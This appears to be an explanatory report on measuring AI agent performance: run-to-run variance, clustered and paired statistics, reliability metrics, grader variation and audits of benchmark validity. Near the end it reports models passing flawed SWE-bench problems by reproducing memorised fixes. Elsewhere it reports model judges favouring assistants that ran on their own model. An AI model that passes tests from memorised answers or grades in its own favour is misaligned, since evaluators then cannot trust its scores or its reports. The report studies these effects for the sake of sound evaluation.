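The evaluator calculates $D_g$ by subtracting the overall average from the score on each question in group $g$ and adding up the differences. If a model tends to get the questions in a group right or wrong together, the differences add up to a large total, which increases the standard error. If the questions are unrelated, the differences partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. It tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, a reading test, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test.

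Repeated runs of one task also form a group. An evaluator who ran agent A ten times and treated the 1,000 results as independent would report a standard error of 1.5 points, but the correct figure for new tasks is 4.9. Miller warns against this pooling. The confidence interval formula in Mustahsan and colleagues makes the same mistake by dividing by the total number of attempts, although they separate the two sources of variance correctly later in the paper.

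Clustered standard errors need a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, they were too small on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave intervals of the right width at every test size.

Government evaluators have moved towards models of this kind. Luettgau and colleagues fit one hierarchical model to all the results, with runs inside questions, questions inside subject areas, and subject areas inside broader domains. NIST recommends a close relative, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form it gives the system an ability $a$ and each question an easiness $d_i$, and combines them as

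$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a + d_i$$

The model estimates everything together, so results from one group inform the estimates for similar groups. For example, a low score on one reasoning test pulls down the estimate for another that has only a few results. Luettgau and colleagues say this gives stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, a sample size at which they consider standard methods such as t-tests unreliable. Working with so few results is useful for evaluating agents, because a single attempt at a task can cost hundreds of dollars.

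NIST's statistical model makes extra assumptions about how ability and difficulty combine. It produced narrower intervals than plain averages did, but those intervals can be trusted only if the assumptions hold. Fitting the model can help researchers check the assumptions and find problems with the benchmark. When NIST estimated how difficult each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, was for 22 AI models, the estimates had little relation to the difficulty labels that the question writers had assigned.

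### Intraclass correlation as a measure of stability

The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation that lies between tasks:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

A's intraclass correlation is 1 and B's is 0. Medical researchers use this measure to check whether two raters agree about the same patients, and Mustahsan and colleagues propose that evaluators of agents report it alongside accuracy. They borrow medicine's rule of thumb that 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate and anything lower is poor. In their example, two agents both score 73%, but one has an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and the other 0.30, so a single run of the second is much less likely to predict its next result on the same task.

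The ICC also determines how much repeated runs help. Ten runs multiply the variance of a score by $\mathrm{ICC} + (1-\mathrm{ICC})/10$. With 100 tasks, both agents have a standard error of 4.4 points with one run. Ten runs reduce it to 3.7 for the agent with an ICC of 0.66 and to 2.7 for the agent with an ICC of 0.30.

Mustahsan and colleagues found that estimates of the intraclass correlation settled after 8 to 16 runs per task for structured work but needed at least 32 for complex reasoning. With few runs, an evaluator must also correct for chance variation in how often each task is solved. Over ten runs, B would solve some tasks eight times and others four by chance, even though all the tasks are equally hard for it.

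The intraclass correlation can mislead as a grade for reliability. An agent C with a 95% chance of passing each task would have an intraclass correlation of 0, the worst possible value, because its chances don't differ between tasks. A has a perfect 1, yet it fails 40 tasks every time. C's pass^5 is 77% against A's 60%, so most users would consider C more dependable. When one agent replaces another inside a larger system, Mustahsan and colleagues advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. A team following that rule would refuse to replace A with C. The intraclass correlation is better for planning how many runs to do and for showing whether failures fall on the same tasks, while pass^k measures dependability more directly.

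### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Most evaluators want to know whether one system is better than another. If both attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task, because a hard task tends to lower both scores and drops out of the difference. The variance of the difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_1-\bar s_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\bar s_1)+\mathrm{Var}(\bar s_2)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\bar s_1,\bar s_2)$$

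The last term, the covariance, is positive when the same tasks are hard for both systems. Miller calls the resulting gain in precision "free" because it needs no extra runs.

Suppose an old version of an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and a new version solves 68. If the evaluator treats the scores as coming from separate tests, the difference is 8 points with a standard error of 6.8, so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +21 and the gain could be luck. Now suppose the evaluator compares the same runs task by task and finds that the results differed on only twelve tasks, ten solved only by the new version and two only by the old. The standard error falls to 3.4 and the interval runs from about 1 to 15 points, which supports the claim that the new version is better.

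Pairing can also weaken a claim that one model is better. Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, and compares them on three benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on one, and Dreadnought leads by 3.1 and 2.7 on the others. With pairing, and with clustering on MGSM, only Galleon's lead is larger than chance would easily produce, even though Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks. Galleon's lead comes from a benchmark with 5,000 questions, while one of Dreadnought's comes from a benchmark with 164.

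### How many runs a comparison needs

Evaluators can work out before a test how many runs they will need. They choose a significance level, usually 5%, which is the chance of announcing a difference when there is none. They also choose the power, usually 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size. For a fixed set of tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of runs per system as

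$$r \geq 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run, $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, and the two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. At 5% and 80% they are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.8.

The typical run-to-run standard deviation in their experiments was 1.5 points. To detect a difference of 2 points, an evaluator needs $2 \times (2.8 \times 1.5/2)^2 = 8.8$ runs of each system, or nine after rounding up. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about four times as many, or 36 runs of each system. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the total for both systems is 9,000 attempts for the 2-point difference and 36,000 for the 1-point difference. The formula also assumes that the evaluator knows $\sigma$ in advance. An evaluator who has to estimate it from the same nine runs needs a tenth run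 of each system.

Nine runs would show that one system does better on these tasks. A claim about new tasks also depends on how many tasks there are. Miller's formula for that number is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2+\sigma_1^2/K_1+\sigma_2^2/K_2\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ measures how much the gap between the two systems varies from task to task, $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are their within-task variances, $K_1$ and $K_2$ are the numbers of runs of each system, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. With plausible values and no within-task variance, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

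Many tests have far fewer questions. In Miller's example, going from one run to ten on a 198-question test reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to under 8. Even with unlimited runs, it would stay above 6.5, because more runs don't reduce $\omega^2$. A team trying to prove a 2-point gain on new tasks with such a test would waste money on more runs.

Running each system only once can easily produce the wrong ranking. In *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025), the best reasoning method on one test beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, so a single comparison would have put the weaker method first almost a quarter of the time.

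### What more runs can't repair

A standard error estimates how far a score typically falls from the system's average on tasks like those in the test. It doesn't account for any difference between that average and what the evaluator wants to know. The expected squared error of a score is its variance plus the square of its bias, and repeated runs reduce only the variance.

Suppose the clinic's doctors wrote the fifty stored complaints in full sentences, while its nurses type short fragments. If the tool gets 90% of the full-sentence complaints right and 70% of the fragments, a thousand runs on the stored complaints will measure the 90% to within a fraction of a point, but the nurses will still get bad advice three times in ten. Adding more complaints from the same doctors wouldn't help, because those would be in full sentences too.

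Errors in scoring have the same effect. If the answer key is wrong on five tasks out of 100, the scorer marks correct answers to those five as failures in every run. A model that finds the answers online could also do so in every run.

The International Network therefore asks evaluators to settle what they are measuring before writing any code. They should define the ability, explain why their tasks represent it, and decide whether the score is meant to predict something in the real world. If software grades the answers, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. The Network also warns that automating an evaluation can push evaluators towards measuring whatever a machine can score easily. The clinic can have software check a thousand times whether a reply contains "see a doctor", but that won't show whether the nurse read the reply or the woman reached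 the hospital.

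## Experiments that repeat the same test

In 2024, researchers ran five language models ten times each on eight common tasks, using settings meant to make them deterministic. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. Newer models have since replaced those five, and agents have more chances to vary because they work through many steps. Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology have now measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated.

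### Ten runs of every agent

The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that people reported in open-source software. The agent gets the project's code and a description of the problem, and its repair passes if the automated tests succeed. Some tests reject correct repairs, but they do so in every run, so this adds nothing to the variation. Three open-weight models each ran with two scaffolds and at two temperatures, zero and the temperature its makers suggest. Ten runs of each of the twelve configurations produced 60,000 attempts, which averaged about 31 tool calls each.

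| Model and scaffold | Suggested temperature: average score (standard deviation) | Temperature zero: average score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
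| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym scored from 21.4% to 26.4%, so a team that published only its best run would have overstated the average by 2.5 points. The gap tends to widen as the number of runs grows, so the standard deviation is better for comparing studies. At the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time, and by 3 points or more about one time in six.

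Some differences in the table are far too big to be noise. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other, a gap that would be clear with fewer than ten runs.

Setting the temperature to zero didn't make any configuration more stable. The standard deviation stayed the same in two cases and rose in four, though each figure comes from only ten runs, so chance could explain the increases. One model, DeepSWE-preview, scored 11 points lower at temperature zero with one scaffold and 15 points lower with the other.

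The researchers then compared the attempts token by token to find where they first differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the suggested temperature and the 56th at temperature zero (greedy decoding). Both are within the first 1% of the attempt, so greedy decoding delayed the split, but the effects of the split could still build up over almost the whole attempt.

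A small difference between two attempts can decide the result. Qwen3-32B was asked twice, at temperature zero, to change how Paginator, a part of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, behaves in a loop. Both attempts produced the same 93 tokens, but then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and introduced a syntax error. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

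### How many tasks are uncertain

The standard deviations also contain information about the tasks. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent averaged 31.4%. If it had a 31.4% chance of solving every one of the 500 tasks, its score would have a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.314 \times 0.686}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. The observed figure was 1.0, which means less than a quarter of the variance. The chances must therefore differ a great deal between tasks, with most of them close to 0 or 1.

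For example, 100 tasks could be coin flips while the agent always solved 107 of the others and always failed the remaining 293. That would give an average of 31.4% and a standard deviation of 1.0. The real tasks won't divide so neatly, and ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8, all below 2.1.

The same model was less consistent with R2E-Gym. Its pass@5 and pass^5 imply that in five attempts it would typically solve 15.5% of the tasks every time, fail 47.1% every time, and get mixed results on the other 37.4%. If tasks vary independently, that many mixed results should produce a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the observed value was 1.5. The total score therefore seems to vary mainly because results on individual tasks vary, rather than because some runs are bad throughout.

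Devstral-2 with nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. Even so, among the tasks it solved at least once in five attempts, it also failed at least once on about a third.

### Tasks that an agent can pass but doesn't always

Harder tests with newer models give similar results. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks graded by fixed programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed five runs of 87 tasks, passing 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. In *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026), the makers of a coding assistant ran it five times with the model GLM-5.1 on 32 programming conversations. It passed the automatic checks at least once on 31 conversations and every time on 15.

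| Agent and test | Passed at least once in five | Passed all five | All five, as a share of at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym, SWE-bench Verified | 52.9% | 15.5% | 29% |
| Devstral-2 with nano-agent, SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 49.1% | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Agents' Last Exam | 27.6% | 13.8% | 50% |
| GLM-5.1, AgentLens | 96.9% | 46.9% | 48% |

The last column depends on the number of runs. If each agent attempted every task ten times instead of five, it would pass a few more tasks at least once and fewer tasks on every attempt.

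As at KTH, the instability was concentrated in some of the tasks, and the median task's score hardly changed between runs. Sediqin and colleagues attribute 78% of the variation in Sonnet 4.6's scores to differences between tasks and 22% to differences between runs.

Sediqin and colleagues also ran five models five times each on 50 of the tasks and counted how often a model's scores for a task fell into different bands (pass, partial or fail). The share ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Sonnet 4.6. But in Sonnet's earlier runs on all 87 tasks, with the same settings, only 25% of tasks changed band. At that rate, a random 50 of the 87 would include about 13 unstable tasks, whereas the second set of runs found 23. Sediqin and colleagues publish both figures and treat measured stability as a sample too. An evaluator who wants to rank agents by stability would need to repeat the whole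 set of runs.

Tasks that passed in the recorded run tended to do worse when repeated, and tasks that failed tended to do better. This happens when tasks are grouped by a result that depends partly on luck. The two effects cancel in the average, so the overall score can stay steady while the list of solved tasks changes.

Models from the second half of 2026 also give inconsistent results when a test is repeated. Sediqin and colleagues examined five public runs for each of five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks. Of the 180 passes in the agents' earliest runs, 68 were on tasks that the same agent failed in at least one other run. Fable 5.1 passed 43 tasks in its earliest run and failed 21 of them in at least one other run.

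### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

An agent's results may also change when someone rewords the request or a tool fails, and repeating an identical test won't reveal this. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) borrowed a broader idea of reliability from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They divide reliability into four dimensions and measure them with twelve metrics, each from 0 to 1.

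| Dimension | Question | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs give the same results, by similar steps and at a similar cost? | Average of separate scores for results, steps and cost |
| Robustness | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail, data formats change or the request is reworded? | Accuracy under each change divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Does the agent's stated confidence match its results? | 1 minus the average of (confidence − result)² |
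| Safety | How often does the agent break rules, and how badly? | 1 minus (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

The score for consistent results, which they call outcome consistency, is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs that solved task $t$. A task that the agent solves in every run, or in none, contributes 1. A task that it solves half the time contributes 0. With enough runs, the score equals twice the chance that two runs agree on a task, minus one. A score of 0.8 therefore means that two runs agree on 90% of the tasks, which is roughly what DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent achieved at KTH.

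Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's steps across runs by looking at which kinds of action it took and in what order. They also measure how much quantities such as time and spending varied. Their overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out of it because an average could hide a rare disaster.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 research tasks that require web browsing and work with files. In τ-bench, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for simulated airline customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. Every agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made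 tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents after each task how confident they were.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence came closer to their actual success rate. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when a request was reworded. Outcome consistency stayed low, and on GAIA the agents didn't get noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong.

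### What the reliability metrics reward

Outcome consistency is as high for tasks an agent always fails as for tasks it always solves. Agent A, which always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40, has an outcome consistency of 1. Suppose a new version still solves the 60 every time and solves the other 40 half the time. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80% and pass^5 from 60% to 61%, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6.

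Agents often go through a stage of completing a previously impossible task only some of the time before they master it, which could explain some of the gap between accuracy and reliability. Rabanser and colleagues would answer that agent A's failures are at least predictable. That helps only if its owner can recognise the 40 tasks in advance, which is easier on a benchmark than with new requests.

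The metric also depends on accuracy more than its designers intend. An agent with average accuracy $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$. This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy but 0.81 at both 5% and 95%, so very weak agents look consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, and they suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task. Another explanation is that small models fail the same tasks every time. The researchers say low accuracy is the likely reason some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

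Using five runs per task also raises the expected score above its true value. If the true value is $C$, the expected result from $K$ runs is $1/K + (1-1/K)\,C$, so an agent that flips a coin on every task, which has a true value of 0, will average 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten. This doesn't change the order of agents within the study, but it would distort a comparison with a study that used a different number of runs.

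Predictability, by contrast, favours accurate models. An agent that reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95, while one that always reports 50% and is right half the time scores 0.75. In both cases, the confidence scores don't help identify which answers are wrong. The newer models therefore had a built-in advantage on a third of the overall score. Reliability still lagged, which makes the finding somewhat stronger.

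Consistent results count for only one ninth of the overall score, while taking similar steps at a similar cost counts for two ninths. An auditor may care about the steps, but a customer who wants a refund probably doesn't, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that some users will want to leave that part out. They also acknowledge that the total doesn't measure reliability in the engineering sense, the probability that a system works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. There is no agreement yet on what counts as a failure for agents, or on the mix of requests they should face.

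Four early readers of the study's preprint found a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation, which the researchers corrected in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. After comments from the conference's reviewers, the researchers considered a title that made clear they were measuring reliability and not defining it, but they kept the original because others had already cited it.

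Later results are mixed on whether newer models vary less. On Terminal-Bench, Sediqin and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 varied less than Opus 5, and GPT-6.1 Sol less than GPT-5.6 Sol, although both differences were small enough to be due to chance. On Agents' Last Exam, Opus 5.5 varied more than its predecessor.

### Easy questions that a model must always get right

Agents may be inconsistent on these benchmarks because the tasks are hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on elementary questions instead. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The Google researchers wrote 544 prompts in 136 families, each with four closely related versions of a question, and gave them to 18 models in November.

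The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try and succeeded at least once in every prompt family. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the versions in a family. The best reached 92.4%, and *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies it as GPT-6.2 Astra. For the weakest of the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding consistently.

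The fall from about 97% to 86% is smaller than independent errors would produce. With four tries at each of four versions, a model with an independent 3% chance of error on each try would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The best models' errors must therefore have been concentrated in relatively few families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception, where longer reasoning helped far less than it did with text.

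Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Because this removed the questions that those models always got right, the 14% of families that the best models failed isn't an estimate of how often they fail at easy questions. The measure also combines failures where a model gives different answers to the same prompt with failures where it gives the same wrong answer every time to one version of a question.

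### When the grader varies

A score can also change because the grader judged the same work differently. If the grader's errors are independent of the agent's variation, the variance within a task is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma_w^2 = \sigma_{\text{agent}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{grader}}^2$$

An evaluator can separate variation in the grading from variation in the outputs by saving each output and grading it several times. Sediqin and colleagues did this with the programs that grade Agents' Last Exam. Five gradings of the same output gave the same verdict on all 108 tasks, so the instability they found came from the agents and their surroundings.

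No program can fully check work such as writing documentation, so evaluators use people or other models. In AgentLens, Podivilov and colleagues calculate an overall score by averaging the result of automatic checks with five scores from a model judge, which cover matters such as whether the assistant followed instructions and how pleasant it was. Over five runs with GLM-5.1, the overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 0.94. The automatic checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score, although they are one of six components.

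The remaining 39.5% came through the judge's scores. This is best read as a rough upper limit on the judge's inconsistency, because even a perfectly consistent judge would have given a lower score when the assistant did worse work in one run. The assistant doesn't account for all of the 60.5% either, because the "user" in each conversation was another language model, and its messages could vary too.

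The choice of judge had a clearer effect. Podivilov and colleagues had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare the same pairs of conversations, one with an assistant running on GPT-5.5 and the other with an assistant running on Sonnet 4.6. The judges chose different winners in 23% of 157 comparisons. In 18% of comparisons, each judge preferred the assistant that ran on its own model, and in 5% each preferred the assistant that ran on the other judge's model. The judges disagreed 11 times on pleasantness, the most subjective measure, and each time they chose the assistants that ran on their own models. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 assistant on average.

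Agreement between people depends on what they have to judge. Two annotators working for Sediqin and colleagues agreed on 48 of 50 messages when deciding whether an agent had claimed success, which a reader can tell from a single message. Podivilov and colleagues had people compare whole coding sessions in small, informal trials. Their impression was that people agreed with each other no better than with a model judge, because applying several pages of criteria to a long record is exhausting. Even maintainers of the same software project can disagree about whether to accept a change.

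Random grading errors distort pass^k and pass@k more than they distort an average. Suppose the clinic's tool is always right, but its grader wrongly fails one reply in twenty. The average score drops only to 95%, while pass^5 drops to 77%. If the tool were always wrong and the grader wrongly passed one reply in twenty, pass@5 would be 23% instead of 0%. Taking the majority of three independent gradings would cut the grader's error rate from 5% to 0.7%, but it wouldn't remove a bias like the judges' preference for their own models.

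### Verdicts and consequences

An agent's behaviour can vary between runs even when the verdict on it doesn't. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated 50 tasks in which an agent reads a patient's record and may order tests, drugs or referrals. With Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed orders in 43 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between five identical runs. In 28 tasks, the differences included the dose, the recorded value or the code for the item ordered. In 26 tasks, the agent placed an order in some runs and none in others.

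The benchmark marked 22 of the 43 tasks as failures in every run. Each of those tasks would score a perfect 1 on outcome consistency, even though the agent issued different orders for the same patient across runs. The benchmark doesn't carry out the orders, so the stored records never changed. The model is small and passed only 18% of its attempts, so these rates are weak evidence about the best agents. But any test that reduces an order to pass or fail can miss such differences.

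A changed verdict may also be unimportant. The failed Django repair broke the program's syntax, so a developer who ran the code would see an error immediately and could ask the agent to try again. That repair counts as one failed attempt, and so does a wrong refund, which might go unnoticed until a customer complained.

The repeated tests can't show which failures matter, because nobody in them could be harmed. The airline's customers and the users in AgentLens were simulated. Rabanser and colleagues do estimate the severity of failures, but they do so by having a language model read the record of each attempt and rate what might have happened. They also point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful to someone who checks its work and unacceptable if it acts alone. Kelly and colleagues selected questions partly for "Shock Value", meaning that a failure by a leading model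 would look absurd. That criterion includes harmless errors, such as miscounting the mugs in a picture, and would miss a single unnecessary drug order in five runs, which could injure a patient.

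## Audits of what benchmarks measure

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that the KTH researchers ran 120 times. OpenAI had released it only 18 months earlier. When software engineers inspected the problems that one of OpenAI's models kept failing, they found that the automated tests were often at fault. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the answers. Auditors have found similar faults in other benchmarks, and repeated runs can't reveal them.

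### Four kinds of validity

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use standards from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities and traits, to assess the claims people make from a score, since one score can support some claims and not others. Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They consider this reasonable evidence that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons as well as a human expert, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability.

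| Kind of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks cover everything the claim is about? | A "reasoning" test made up of olympiad problems leaves out common sense |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with a standard that evaluators already trust? | Models that do well on olympiad problems also do well on an established test of commonsense reasoning |
| Predictive | Do the scores forecast later results? | The version of the clinic's tool that scores higher on stored complaints gives nurses better advice after launch |
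| Construct | Does the test measure all of the intended quality and nothing else? | An olympiad score reflects mathematical reasoning and not memory of published solutions |

Predictive validity is a form of criterion validity in which the trusted standard is a later outcome. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning or trustworthiness, so claims about constructs need the most evidence. A test that fails as a measure of reasoning may still support a narrower claim about olympiad problems.

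Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. If those benchmarks don't measure risk, the Act could impose its heaviest duties on the wrong developers.

### A review of 445 benchmark papers

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues checked how well benchmark makers support their claims. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine experts then selected 445 papers that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered 21 questions about each.

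| What the paper did | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Defined the quality it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Chose all its tasks because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Chose some of its tasks for that reason | 27.0% |
| Drew at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
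| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) described contested qualities such as harmlessness, so only about two papers in five had a definition that most researchers would accept.

Tasks that are easy to obtain can be unrepresentative in ways that evaluators may not notice. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American maths exam that students sit without a calculator. The exam's writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score doesn't measure how well it handles larger numbers, which are harder for language models.

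The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers and agreed moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, such as OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist with eight parts. It asks the makers of a benchmark to:

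- define the quality and say what the definition leaves out
- keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score
- choose representative tasks
- explain any reuse of older data
- test for leaked questions and hold some questions back
- report uncertainty
- analyse the errors that models make
- justify the claim that the test measures the quality

Bean and colleagues try the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. Its makers wrote new questions, clearly defined what they were measuring and reported results over several runs. But they didn't analyse errors or hold any questions back, and models have since done much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school maths, but they are less sure about extending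 that claim to logical reasoning.

### Wrong answers and strict graders

People checked GSM8K before its release, but some of its answers were still wrong. When other researchers turned it into a multiple-choice test, they copied the errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a question whose correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, so a model can get credit only by choosing a wrong answer.

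Grading software can also cause errors. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes graders that accept "4" but reject "4.00".

Hard tests are especially prone to errors in their answer keys because few people can check the answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of expert-level questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition, cites an estimate by the research lab FutureHouse that about 30% of the original exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong.

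FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, had even more errors. Its developer, the research group Epoch AI, once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, and concluded that another 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. In May 2026, the *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones out of 350, or 42%. Some of the problems that had seemed beyond the models may have had incorrect reference answers.

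Errors like these distort scores more than they distort comparisons between models, if every model loses marks on the same questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested this on medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the official answers to 612 questions without seeing any model's answers, and a second reviewer tried to defend each official answer that Opus disputed. The reviewer gave up defending 125 of them, though some of these may be right, since the audit relied on models throughout. Deleting those 125 questions raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points and did not change their order, except to separate two that had tied. A hospital choosing between these models would probably have made the same choice with the faulty questions included, but one that required a score of 90% might have rejected a model that deserved to pass.

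### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its problems from 12 open-source Python projects and used the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. Some of those tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%).

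In 49 problems the tests were too narrow because they required details the task didn't mention. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In 26 problems the tests were too wide. In one, the developers of SymPy, a maths library, had fixed three bugs in a single change. The task describes one of the bugs, but the tests check all three. The other seven had assorted flaws.

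OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited, but that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because it chose problems that were hard for its model. Still, the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left little room for genuine improvement.

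A model could still pass a flawed problem if it had memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included a statement that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

To look for more cases, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem for up to 15 turns. Each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's ID. GPT-5 could see the fix and could have given hints, so a separate model checked the strongest cases for such hints.

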